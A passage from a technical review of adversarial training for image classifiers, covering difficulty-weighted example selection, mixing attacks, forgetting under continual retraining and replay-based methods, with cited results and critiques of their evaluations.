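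AutoAttack exposed a larger one. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-18 at 8/255. TRADES, which appears in the table, is a training loss that combines accuracy on clean images with a penalty when an attack changes the output. Margin weighting is the group's replacement for GAIRAT's step count.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
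| Ordinary PGD training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 48.40% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| PGD training with margin weights | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| TRADES with margin weights | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT's accuracy is almost six points higher than that of ordinary training under PGD, but more than eleven points lower under AutoAttack. In another set of runs in the same paper, its AutoAttack accuracy is 36.32%, still far below the baseline.

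Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks. They argue that training on one attack shouldn't be expected to stop all others, and suggest adding more attacks to the training. That argument doesn't explain why GAIRAT did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which also used only PGD.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on GAIRAT, kept the idea of weighting by distance but blamed how it was measured. They describe one image that survived 50 steps of ordinary PGD but fooled the model at step 15 of a PGD variant with a better step rule, so the step count had made a vulnerable image look safe. With ten steps, κ also takes only a few values, and the images at the maximum include both safe ones and some on which the attack nearly succeeded.

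Their replacement is the probabilistic margin:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} p_k(x')$$

The margin is positive if the model still gives the correct answer, zero at the decision boundary and negative beyond it. One run of the model on a stored example gives its current margin, so the margin suits a pool of stored examples better than κ does. A smooth curve converts the margin to a weight that falls as the margin rises.

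Weighting examples by margin improved accuracy under AutoAttack only with TRADES. With ordinary PGD training, accuracy was slightly lower than without the weights. The gain with TRADES was 2.5 points on ResNet-18 but 0.5 on a wider network, where repeated runs varied by 0.2 to 0.4. The weights were also much steeper in ordinary training, where moving from a margin of 0 to −0.5 multiplies the weight by about 75 before scaling within the batch, compared with about 1.5 with the TRADES settings. Gentler weights may be safer, but the loss also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the steepness or the loss explains the results.

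### Training on the hardest examples alone

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, defined difficulty by ranking. For each training image, they averaged the loss on its attacked version over the whole of training. An image's score is the share of the training set with a higher average loss, with ties counting half:

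$$d(x) = P\big(\bar L(x) < \bar L(\tilde x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar L(x) = \bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss and $\tilde x$ is an image drawn at random from the set. Images with scores near 0 are among the hardest, and those with scores near 1 are among the easiest.

They then trained ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD for 200 passes on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000. Robust test accuracy declined late in training with the random images but not with the easiest ones. With the hardest images, it never rose significantly above the 10% expected from guessing, and changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the length of training did not help. The easiest and hardest sets each had 1,000 images from every class, so missing classes do not explain these results. The pattern held on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

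Networks trained on the hard images without attacks, or with FGSM, still reached test accuracy well above chance. Many of the hardest images were ambiguous or even mislabelled, which may be one reason PGD training failed on them. A PGD-trained network has to give the same label throughout the neighbourhood of each image, so a wrong label does more damage than in ordinary training.

In a run on the full training set, the network first fitted the easy images. The loss on the hardest groups fell fastest late in training, while robust accuracy on the test set dropped. Liu and colleagues also trained on progressively larger sets, beginning with the easiest images. More data improved the best model of each run, chosen on separate validation images, but did not always improve the final one. The hard images helped as long as training stopped before the network fitted them too closely.

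Giving hard images less weight also helped. Liu and colleagues used a fast training method that stores each image's perturbation and reuses it as the next starting point. Weighting images by the probability of the correct class under attack raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%. They also fine-tuned an already robust network on extra data, which resembles a retraining cycle more closely. Five passes of ordinary adversarial training raised that network's accuracy from 52.01% to 55.49%. With lower weights for hard images and a KL penalty like the one in MART, accuracy reached 56.99%.

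### Why both kinds of emphasis can work

Robust overfitting is the gradual fall in robust test accuracy while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues blame the growing majority of easy examples, which leave little room for learning from vulnerable ones. Liu and colleagues argue the opposite, blaming the effort to fit hard examples, and cite GAIRAT's failure as evidence. That evidence is weak, because Hitaj and colleagues traced the failure to masked gradients caused by rescaling the loss, and weights that strongly favour easy images might mask gradients too.

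MART is easier to reconcile with the hard-image experiments. It puts its extra weight on the KL penalty, which pulls the model's output on the attacked image towards its output on the clean image. If the model is unsure about the clean image or gets it wrong, its clean output is easier to match than the correct label. MART therefore gives hard images more weight without making the model fit their labels more strongly. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for using the KL penalty in their fine-tuning.

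Selection rules also differ in which examples they treat as "hard". Suppose three attacked images have margins of 0.02, −0.02 and −0.9. A rule that picks images nearest the boundary takes the first two, while a top-loss rule starts with the third, which the model gets confidently wrong, possibly because of a bad label. GAIRAT and margin weighting both give large weights to images on the wrong side of the boundary, so they emphasise some of the same doubtful cases as a top-loss rule. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention the option of discarding clean images far on the wrong side as outliers, but they chose not to.

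Friendly adversarial training avoids the most extreme examples by weakening the attack. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the example, or a few steps later, which also saves computation. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, this raised clean accuracy by about three points over ordinary PGD training but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by one point. The method is reasonable if clean accuracy matters more than robustness, but there is little evidence that less extreme examples alone make a network more robust.

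The evidence favours including hard examples in a retraining quota but not filling the quota with them. Liu and colleagues' failed runs used only the hardest fifth of the training images, whereas MART used all the images.

### Recent work on training with less data

In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) generate adversarial examples for only part of each batch and train on the remaining images unperturbed. One version selects images near the decision boundary, and the other selects images whose gradients with respect to the weights point in the same direction as those of most of the batch. On CIFAR-10 and a handwritten-digit dataset, they report robustness comparable to or better than that of full PGD training, with up to 50% less computation spent on attacks.

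Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, instead select the images on which small pixel changes affect the loss least. Their method, EasyCore, averages the size of each image's loss gradient with respect to the input over the course of training, and keeps the images with the lowest averages. With TRADES training, adversarial accuracy was up to 5% higher than with other methods of choosing a subset.

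Both findings can be right. Ye and colleagues keep the unselected images as clean data and compare their method with full adversarial training. Ramesh and colleagues drop the unselected images and compare EasyCore with other small subsets. A subset with no hard images may be easier to learn from than one made mostly of hard images and still be worse than the full set.

Scoring examples can take as much compute as pruning them saves. *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) notes that most pruning methods need a full training run or a compute-heavy optimisation before they can rank examples, and calls pruning for adversarial training relatively underexplored. Reusing scores from another network may help, since Liu and colleagues found that difficulty scores from different networks differed by less than 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from FGSM and PGD differed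 by about 0.17, so a developer who changes the attack should recompute them.

### Clean data, wrong labels and near-duplicates

The share of clean data ranges from none in Mądry and colleagues' training to half of each batch in Kurakin and colleagues', but the training loops differ in too many other ways to tell which share is best. Wang, Zou and colleagues' experiments suggest that which inputs are left clean can matter more than how many. Leaving 13% of images unattacked did serious harm when those images were misclassified ones, but little harm otherwise. A team could test the effect of the share by training once with 20% clean data and once with 50%, choosing the clean inputs at random both times.

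Wrong labels are especially dangerous under a top-loss rule. If 20 of 1,000 candidates have wrong labels, a random selection of 100 contains two of them on average. If those 20 have the highest losses, a top-loss selection of 100 contains all of them, and the model trains on wrong answers for a fifth of its selected examples. Checking the highest-loss examples by hand is therefore a good use of limited reviewing time.

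Self-adaptive training handles doubtful labels automatically by gradually mixing the model's own predictions into them. It also gives less weight to examples without a confident target. Liu and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of the images had an average weight of about 0.4, compared with near 1 for the easiest tenth. But the method can make a model's existing mistakes permanent, so it doesn't replace checking inputs that matter.

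Near-duplicates build up when a team attacks the same input from several starting points or in several cycles. At a budget of 8/255, two attacked versions of one image differ by at most 16/255 at any pixel, and they often have similar losses. If one ranks in the top 100, the others probably do too, which is much like giving that image several times the weight. The team can easily limit these near-duplicates if it records which original input each example came from. For text, it also needs to compare the added strings, because one string may work on hundreds of unrelated prompts.

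### Measuring the diversity of a selection

The simplest measure is class coverage, which compares the number of selected examples in each class with the number in the data. It requires no extra work when labels exist, but it doesn't measure variety within a class. For example, forty photographs of cats on sofas would meet a quota for cats without including any cats outdoors.

Clustering can measure some of that variety. A developer runs each input through a network and groups inputs with similar activations in a late layer. The developer can then summarize a selection by the chance that two random draws from it, with replacement, come from the same cluster. For cluster shares q₁, q₂ and so on, this chance is the sum of the squared shares. A selection split equally among four clusters gives 25%, and a selection from a single cluster gives 100%. The result depends on the number of clusters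 used to group the inputs, so that number should stay the same when comparing selections.

The average distance between pairs of examples in feature space shows how spread out a selection is, without any clustering. For 100 examples, this means computing 4,950 distances. A selection rule can also start with one example and repeatedly add the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far. This covers unusual inputs well, but it also favours corrupted and mislabelled images, which tend to lie far from the rest.

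*Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) describes a selection rule that is less sensitive to such outliers. It selects a subset whose average lies close to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all examples. On CIFAR-100 images attacked with PGD, training on the selected 20% gave 45.41% test accuracy, compared with 43.60% and 40.87% for two other selection rules. These figures measure how well a model learned from attacked data, not how well it resisted new attacks.

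Clustering on features from the model under attack can also mislead, because the attack is designed to shift those features. An attacked image of a cat may end up in a cluster of dogs. Clustering the clean versions of the inputs avoids this, but clustering the attacked versions is still useful for finding groups of similar failures.

### An illustration with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a team has attacked 1,000 images and can train on 100 of them. It has grouped the clean versions into four clusters. The team wants to compare taking the 100 images with the highest loss overall with two quotas, one that takes 25 images from each cluster and one that takes images in proportion to cluster size. Under both quotas, it takes the images with the highest loss in each cluster.

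| Cluster | Candidates | Successful attacks | Top-loss rule | Equal quota | Proportional quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 400 | 300 | 80 | 25 | 40 |
| Cars and trucks | 300 | 120 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| Ships | 200 | 40 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Birds | 100 | 12 | 0 | 25 | 10 |

The top-loss rule gives 80 places to cats and dogs and none to birds, although 12 attacks on birds succeeded. Under this rule, the chance that two draws come from the same cluster is 0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 66.5%, compared with 25% under the equal quota and 30% under the proportional quota.

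The quotas achieve this spread by including easier examples. The equal selection keeps only 45 of the 100 highest-loss images, and the proportional one keeps 60. The equal quota also requires 25 birds, so at least 13 of them must be images the model still classifies correctly. The team could accept those as ordinary training data or give the 13 places to other clusters.

Suppose that the 20 highest-loss images of cats and dogs have wrong labels. All three selections include all 20. The equal quota therefore has only five correctly labeled images among its 25 cats and dogs, even though it spreads the selection across clusters. Drawing 25 cats and dogs at random would include 1.25 wrong labels on average. Checking the highest-loss images by hand and replacing the 20 would remove the errors and keep the correctly labeled hard examples.

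To compare models trained on the three selections, the team should report robust accuracy for each cluster as well as the average. If birds make up 10% of the test images, a 20-point drop in robust accuracy on birds lowers the average by only two points.

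## Varying the attacks and keeping robustness to earlier ones

Attacks change between retraining cycles because the same algorithm finds different examples once the model's weights change, and because researchers keep publishing new kinds of attack. A model trained only on the newest examples can lose its robustness to earlier ones. In the worst case, repeated retraining goes back and forth between the same few models.

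### Why training on the newest attack can go in circles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and developer take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move. The developer trains a linear classifier that has one weight per input feature and outputs +1 or −1. A feature has mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε.

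If the feature's weight is positive, the best attack lowers the feature by ε in class +1 and raises it by ε in class −1. The mean in class +1 becomes μ − ε, which is negative when μ is smaller than ε. In that case, the feature points to the wrong class in the attacked data, and a model trained only on this data gives it a negative or zero weight. The attacker then reverses direction, the mean becomes μ + ε, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again.

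With a mean of 0.3 and a budget of 0.5, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Weight before the attack | Shift in class +1 | Attacked mean in class +1 | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.5 | −0.2 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.5 | 0.8 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.5 | −0.2 | Negative |
| 4 | Negative | +0.5 | 0.8 | Positive |

If this is the only feature and every input equals its class mean, each retrained model classifies all its training examples correctly and all the newly attacked ones wrongly. The models with a negative weight also misclassify every clean input, because the clean mean in class +1 is still 0.3.

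The proof assumes a linear model, class means that mirror each other, and features that are independent within each class. It also assumes that both sides find their exact best reply in every round and that the developer trains only on the latest attacked data. Balcan and colleagues also prove that the weights as a whole never settle, but this requires many such features, strong regularisation and a budget more than twice each feature's mean (above 0.6 for a mean of 0.3). Deep networks break most of these assumptions, so the result is a warning about what can happen and can't predict how a particular network will behave.

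In the same paper, Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s at a budget of 64/255, alternating each attack with five weight updates. By round 10 its robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 80% for a classifier trained with the formula for the worst attack built into its loss. With a single update between attacks the two methods did about equally well, but with two updates the alternating method lost 10 points, and with three it lost almost 20. A retraining cycle makes many more updates before the next attack, so it's more exposed to this problem than a loop that attacks every batch.

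### What a stored pool changes

Balcan and colleagues show that if a feature's mean after the attack is zero in both classes, the best weight for it is zero. At the game's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its move, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.3 rather than the full 0.5. The feature then carries no information about the class on average, so the model gives it zero weight.

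Although the paper does not consider stored pools, a pool can have the same effect. Suppose 80% of the pooled examples come from attacks that produced a mean of −0.2 and 20% from attacks that produced 0.8. The mean of the pool is

$$0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$$

and the feature loses its pull on the weight. An equal split would give 0.3, the same as the clean mean, so the model would go on relying on the feature. In general, the share that has to come from the downward attack is (1 + μ/ε)/2. A feature with a mean of 0.1 needs 60%, so no fixed mixture of two old attacks is right for every feature.

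Repeated retraining can reach the mixture without help. If the classifier has only this feature and the pool keeps an equal number of examples from every round, the pool's mean is −0.2, 0.3, 0.13, 0.05 and 0 after rounds one to five. Later rounds move the mean away from zero again, but after n rounds it is never more than 0.8/n from zero. The old examples stop the model from reversing completely each time.

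*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of why variety can help both sides. Every input in class −1 is at 0, half of class +1 is at −1 and half at +1, and the attacker may move an input by up to 1. One classifier labels an input +1 only if it is left of −0.5, and another only if it is right of 0.5. Either one alone is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs and on all attacked inputs. If the developer tosses a coin to choose between them for each input, the error under attack drops to 75%, because the attacker must move the inputs at 0 left or right without knowing which classifier will receive them.

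If the attacker always moves those inputs to the right, the developer can use the classifier that looks to the left, which then has an error of only 50%. If the attacker also tosses a coin, neither side can gain by changing strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, a nearly stable pair of strategies always exists when both sides may randomise. Mixing attacks in training gives the developer some of this protection against adapting to one predictable attacker, although it still produces a single fixed classifier.

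### Ways to combine attacks

The attacks in the linear game differ only in the direction they push. In practice developers also combine different algorithms, budgets and kinds of change. For one image with the correct label y, let ℓₖ be the loss after attack k, with K attacks in all. The average and worst-case objectives are

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_k \ell_k$$

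The average and worst-case objectives can rank models differently. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4 under three attacks, and another has a loss of 1.2 under all three. The first model has the lower average loss (1.0 against 1.2), but the second has the lower worst-case loss (1.2 against 2.4). The worst-case objective is closer to union accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in the set.

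Both objectives require running all K attacks on every image. A developer can instead run one attack per batch, picked at random. With equal chances, each attack gets the same share of training. Error-weighted sampling picks attack k with probability

$$p_k=\frac{e_k}{\sum_{j} e_j}$$

where e_k is a running average of the model's loss or error under that attack. Running errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would give the three attacks 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% of the batches.

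Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2018, varies the model under attack. The training example is x′ = P(x, y, g), where P is the attack and g is either the current model or one of several previously trained models. In a retraining loop, checkpoints saved from earlier cycles can serve as these other models.

| Method | Attacks run per image | Attacked versions used for training |
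|---|---|---|
| Average loss | K | K |
| Worst loss | K | 1 |
| Random choice | 1 | 1 |
| Error-weighted choice | 1 | 1 |
| Examples from other models | 1, or none if already stored | 1 |

With four ten-step attacks, the average and worst-case methods need 40 attack steps per image, while the sampling methods need ten. Examples from a fixed model can take even less computation over a long run, because a developer can make them once and reuse them. But they can be far too easy, as they were for Mądry and colleagues' robust network. Examples from other models therefore work better alongside fresh attacks than in place of them.

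Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with three of these methods and four attacks. The ℓ∞ attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the usual budget. The ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5. StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and Recolor alters the colours.

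| Method | Clean accuracy | Average over the four attacks | Union accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| Average loss | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| Random choice | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |

The three methods have nearly the same average accuracy, so a team that reported only that figure would miss the worst-case method's seven-point advantage in union accuracy. Random choice matched the average-loss method in about a quarter of the training time. These times include training only up to each network's best pass through the data, so they partly depend on how early that pass came.

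### How much a model forgets

Retraining from scratch whenever a new attack appears takes a lot of compute, and the obvious alternative is to fine-tune the existing model on the new attack. Dai and colleagues trained a network on ℓ2 attacks for 100 passes through the data and then fine-tuned it for ten passes on each new attack. When they used only the newest attack, its accuracy changed as follows:

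| Latest training attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| StAdv | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| Recolor | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

After three updates, union accuracy was almost back where it started. The final network performed much like the initial one on every attack except Recolor, and it had lost nearly all the robustness it gained from StAdv training. Accuracy on ℓ2 attacks fell by 24 points and then recovered when the network trained on ℓ∞, probably because both attacks change pixel values directly. How much a model forgets therefore depends on how similar the new attack is to the old ones. A developer who retested only the ℓ2 attack at the end would have seen a loss of three points.

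The order of the attacks also matters. Zhou and Hua (2024, *Defense without Forgetting*) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and then with FGSM. Its final accuracy against PGD was 17.14%, compared with 42.56% for a network trained on both attacks together. In the opposite order, the final accuracy was 35.21% against PGD and 34.90% against FGSM. They conclude that moving from a hard attack to an easy one causes more forgetting. Their example may overstate the effect, because training on FGSM can destroy robustness to PGD even in a network that never trained on PGD.

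Zhou and Hua found the same pattern with two budgets for PGD. A network trained at 80/255 and then at 8/255 had 10.89% accuracy at 80/255, compared with 39.35% for the reverse order. The 39.35% is hard to trust because a PGD-trained network did barely better than guessing under AutoAttack even at 32/255. If PGD kept the paper's usual ten steps of 2/255, it could move a pixel only 20/255 from its starting point and would have searched little of the 80/255 budget.

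Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies into three types. Replay mixes some earlier examples into the new training. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model's weights or outputs. Architectural methods add new parameters for each new task.

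### Continual robust training

Dai and colleagues combine replay with a penalty they devised, and call the overall procedure continual robust training. They want a model to have some robustness to unseen attacks and to meet a stricter standard after a short grace period for retraining, so each update must be fast enough to finish within that period.

Their penalty limits how far an attack can move the logits, the raw class scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The reason comes from a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks:

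$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\;\le\;M\,(d_1+d_2)+D$$

Here d₁ and d₂ are the greatest distances that the two attacks can move an input's logits, averaged over n sample inputs, and M is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the logits. D allows for sampling error and shrinks as n grows. If M is 1, d₁ is 0.4 and d₂ is 0.7, the two losses differ by at most 1.1 plus D. When neither attack can move the logits far, both losses are close to the clean loss and therefore to each other.

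The training loss adds this distance for the attack in use:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\ell_i+\lambda\,d(x_i)\big)$$

For each of the m training images, ℓᵢ is the loss on the attacked version, d(xᵢ) is the greatest distance the attack can move the logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The whole loss resembles TRADES, with an ordinary distance between logits in place of the KL divergence between probabilities. The classification loss is still needed because a network that gave every image the same logits would have zero penalty. Dai and colleagues estimate the largest distance with a single attack step to save time.

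The experiment with four attacks used λ = 1 for initial training and λ = 0.5 for fine-tuning. The versions with the penalty used it in both stages. The table gives union accuracy over the attacks known at each point.

| Fine-tuning rule | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After Recolor | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 4.24 |
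| Error-weighted | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| Error-weighted, with penalty | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
| Worst loss | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 8.45 |

The penalty slowed forgetting, but when training used only the newest attack, union accuracy still fell to 19.20% by the end. Error-weighted sampling did much better because it kept running the earlier attacks, and adding the penalty to it gained another 5.48 points. To replay earlier attacks, Dai and colleagues keep the clean images and attack programs and compute new examples against the current weights. This avoids storing adversarial examples, which would become outdated as the weights change.

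The penalty roughly doubled initial training time, from 8.68 to 17.17 hours. Over the whole sequence, error-weighted training with the penalty took 26.86 hours, and worst-case fine-tuning without it took 26.75. Their union accuracies, 34.92% and 36.02% respectively, are too close to rank with only one figure for each. Training with the penalty had the advantages of higher clean accuracy (87.62% against 83.64%) and short updates. Short updates benefit a team that expects many new attacks more than one that will retrain once or twice.

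Robustness to attacks outside training also improved. After the StAdv update, accuracy against Recolor, an attack not yet used in training, was 51.08% for the best network without the penalty and 70.87% for one with it. But robustness to a wider set of attacks remained low. After initial training on ℓ2 attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy over 12 kinds of attack from 0.10% to 5.94%. Adding random noise to images and penalising the resulting change in logits takes less compute and gave 6.23%, but it often lowered union accuracy when used during fine-tuning.

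Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on 144 pairs of attacks, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adding the logit penalty only at the fine-tuning stage raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points. Training from scratch on every attack still gave better results than the sequence of updates on this dataset and on CIFAR-100, but it did not give better average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

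A network can lower a penalty on logit distance by shrinking all its logits, without changing any of its answers. The case of GAIRAT showed that the scale of the logits can make PGD miss adversarial examples. Dai and colleagues tested their main ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results with full AutoAttack, but used a 20-step search for StAdv and Recolor. The largest gain was on StAdv, where the penalty in initial training raised accuracy from 2.08% to 48.23%. A longer search with rescaled logits would show how much of that gain is real.

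### Replay from a fixed store

Rerunning every old attack isn't always possible. A team may have received the adversarial examples without the program that made them, or the attack may take too long to run again. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, keep 1,000 stored images and choose them as follows:

1. After training on an attack, combine its examples with those already in the store.
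2. Make several altered copies of each image, for instance by changing its colours or blanking out a patch.
3. Score the image's uncertainty as the share of copies that do not get the most common answer. If seven of ten copies get the same label, the score is 0.3.
4. Sort the images by score and take them at regular intervals until the store is full.

The store therefore includes images that are easy for the model to classify as well as those near the decision boundary. While the model trains on the next attack, a second loss term penalises differences between its outputs and the previous model's outputs on the stored images. This is a form of distillation, in which one network is trained to match another's outputs.

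On CIFAR-10, training on a sequence of attacks without replay or distillation gave 72.49% accuracy against PGD and 60.52% clean accuracy. The full method, which uses both, gave 78.35% against PGD and 81.92% clean. In a separate comparison, replay alone raised clean accuracy to 81.97%, distillation alone to 80.22%, and the two together to 82.92%, so either one alone provides most of the gain in clean accuracy.

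The robust accuracies are not comparable with those of Dai and colleagues. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained on 1,000 images and tested on another 1,000, using only black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals. When they raised the test budget from 8/255 to 32/255, accuracy against twenty-step PGD fell only from 78.4% to 76.7%. An effective attack would have caused a far larger drop, so these tests are weak evidence of the network's robustness to an attacker who knows its weights.

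The store can also lose most of its older examples. Each new attack adds 1,000 examples to the 1,000 already there, and half of the total must then be removed. If examples from different attacks have similar uncertainty scores, the number left from any one attack halves at every stage, so only about 31 of the original 1,000 remain after five further stages. Giving each of the six sets an equal quota would keep about 167. Howe and colleagues' sampling weights also favour recent examples, so a developer using either method should check how many old ones still reach the training set.

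Zhou and Hua keep a copy of the previous model instead of storing old examples, and make substitutes for the old data from the new attack's examples. For some substitutes, they add random noise to a new example and then rotate, crop, flip or partly erase it. For others, they blend two images, with 30% to 70% coming from each. They then train the new model on the new attack, with a penalty that keeps its outputs on the substitutes close to the previous model's.

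For PGD followed by FGSM on CIFAR-10, this raised final accuracy against PGD from 17.14% to 43.00%, while accuracy against FGSM fell from 60.24% to 52.26%. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard regularisation method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, reached only 24.44% against PGD, so constraining outputs worked better here than constraining weights. However, FGSM and PGD are similar attacks, and altered FGSM images may be poor substitutes for images from an attack that warps shapes or changes colours.

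### A separate router for each attack

Replay and regularisation both train a single set of weights to handle every attack. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) add a small component for each attack. They start with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, leave its weights unchanged, and attach a shared set of small trainable modules called experts. Each attack has its own router, a single layer that selects a few experts and weights their outputs.

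When a new attack arrives, training adds a router and updates the experts. To protect earlier knowledge, the method averages the most active experts' old and new weights in equal parts. At test time nobody tells the model which attack it faces, so another component compares the image with a learned description of each attack and chooses the router. That component needs to know what earlier attacks looked like. Instead of keeping images, the method stores the mean and covariance (how features vary together) of each attack's features, and draws artificial features from them:

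$$f = \mu_k + L_k z$$

Here μ_k is the mean for attack k, L_k is a matrix computed from the covariance, and z is a vector of random numbers.

On ImageNet, Wang, Wang and Qian compare their routing method with the fixed-store method of Wang, Ye and colleagues, a team that includes all three of them. After a sequence of five attacks, they report accuracy against PGD of 67.38% with routing and 57.36% with the fixed store, and clean accuracy of 70.34% and 61.01%. For a sequence of seven attacks, accuracy against PGD was 62.83% with routing and 56.47% with the fixed store. The choice of router contributed most. In the five-attack sequence, replacing one shared router with separate routers and the selecting component raised accuracy against PGD from 55.93% to 64.63%, and sampling artificial features raised it further to 67.38%.

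Several of the robustness figures need an independent check. The network's accuracy is higher against AutoAttack (68.49%) than against PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test when it runs on the final model. This would make sense if the test images were generated by attacking another model. In a test with three kinds of budget, "union" accuracy equals the lowest single-attack accuracy for all seven methods. That requires every image classified correctly under the hardest attack to be classified correctly under the others too, which is unlikely for all seven methods.

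The routed network's lead is also much smaller in a sequence made up only of PGD attacks. There it had 51.03% accuracy against 50-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 47.95% for ordinary PGD training. In the five-attack sequence, its lead against PGD was about 30 points. A convincing test would attack the whole system at once, including the component that chooses the router, because an attacker who knows about that component can try to send an image to the wrong router.

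### Storage, compute and attacks tested

The methods differ most in what a team has to keep between cycles:

| Method | What it keeps | Extra computation | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning old attacks, error-weighted (Dai and colleagues) | Clean data and attack programs | One attack per batch, however many attacks are known | 4 in sequence |
| Penalty on logit distance (Dai and colleagues) | Nothing further | One attack step per image; 0.6 to 1.1 hours per update | 4 in sequence, and pairs from 12 kinds |
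| Fixed store with distillation (Wang, Ye and colleagues) | 1,000 images and the previous model | Training on stored images, and runs of the previous model | 5 in each main comparison, from a list of 11 |
| Altered new examples (Zhou and Hua) | The previous model | Runs of both models on the substitutes | FGSM and PGD, with clean images as a third task |
| Separate routers (Wang, Wang and Qian) | A router and feature statistics for each attack | A selection step for every input | 3 to 7 in sequence |

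The routed network needs the least memory to train. Wang, Wang and Qian report 58,000 trainable parameters and peak memory use of about 19 gigabytes, compared with 83 million parameters and 32 gigabytes for the fixed-store method on the same type of network. The memory savings don't depend on the doubtful robustness figures, so the design may be useful to a team without enough memory to retrain a large model. Rerunning old attacks has the best evidence for robustness, because Dai and colleagues tested it with attacks on the final weights, including AutoAttack.

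Error-weighted sampling is easy to adapt to retraining in cycles. Suppose each cycle adds 200 examples and the team has three attacks, which succeed on 10%, 20% and 50% of inputs in a fresh test of the current model. The attacks contribute examples in proportion to those rates, which gives 25, 50 and 125. If the next model has lost robustness to the first attack and the rates are now 60%, 10% and 30%, the attacks contribute 120, 20 and 60 examples, so the first attack gets a larger share without anyone adjusting it.

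The rule needs a cap on each attack's share of the quota. If an attack's budget lets it change the correct answer, its success rate stays high whatever the model learns, and without a cap it would take most of the quota in every cycle. The team also has to keep measuring attacks whose success rate has dropped to zero, since they get no training examples and the model may lose its robustness to them. Handwritten attacks can't be rerun automatically, so the team needs to keep a store of them with a fixed quota for each attack.

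## Raising the perturbation budget

Once a model resists small perturbations, the next cycle can train it on larger ones, but no model can resist perturbations when the budget is large enough. A team therefore needs to choose the final budget before it plans the increases leading up to it.

### Choosing the final budget

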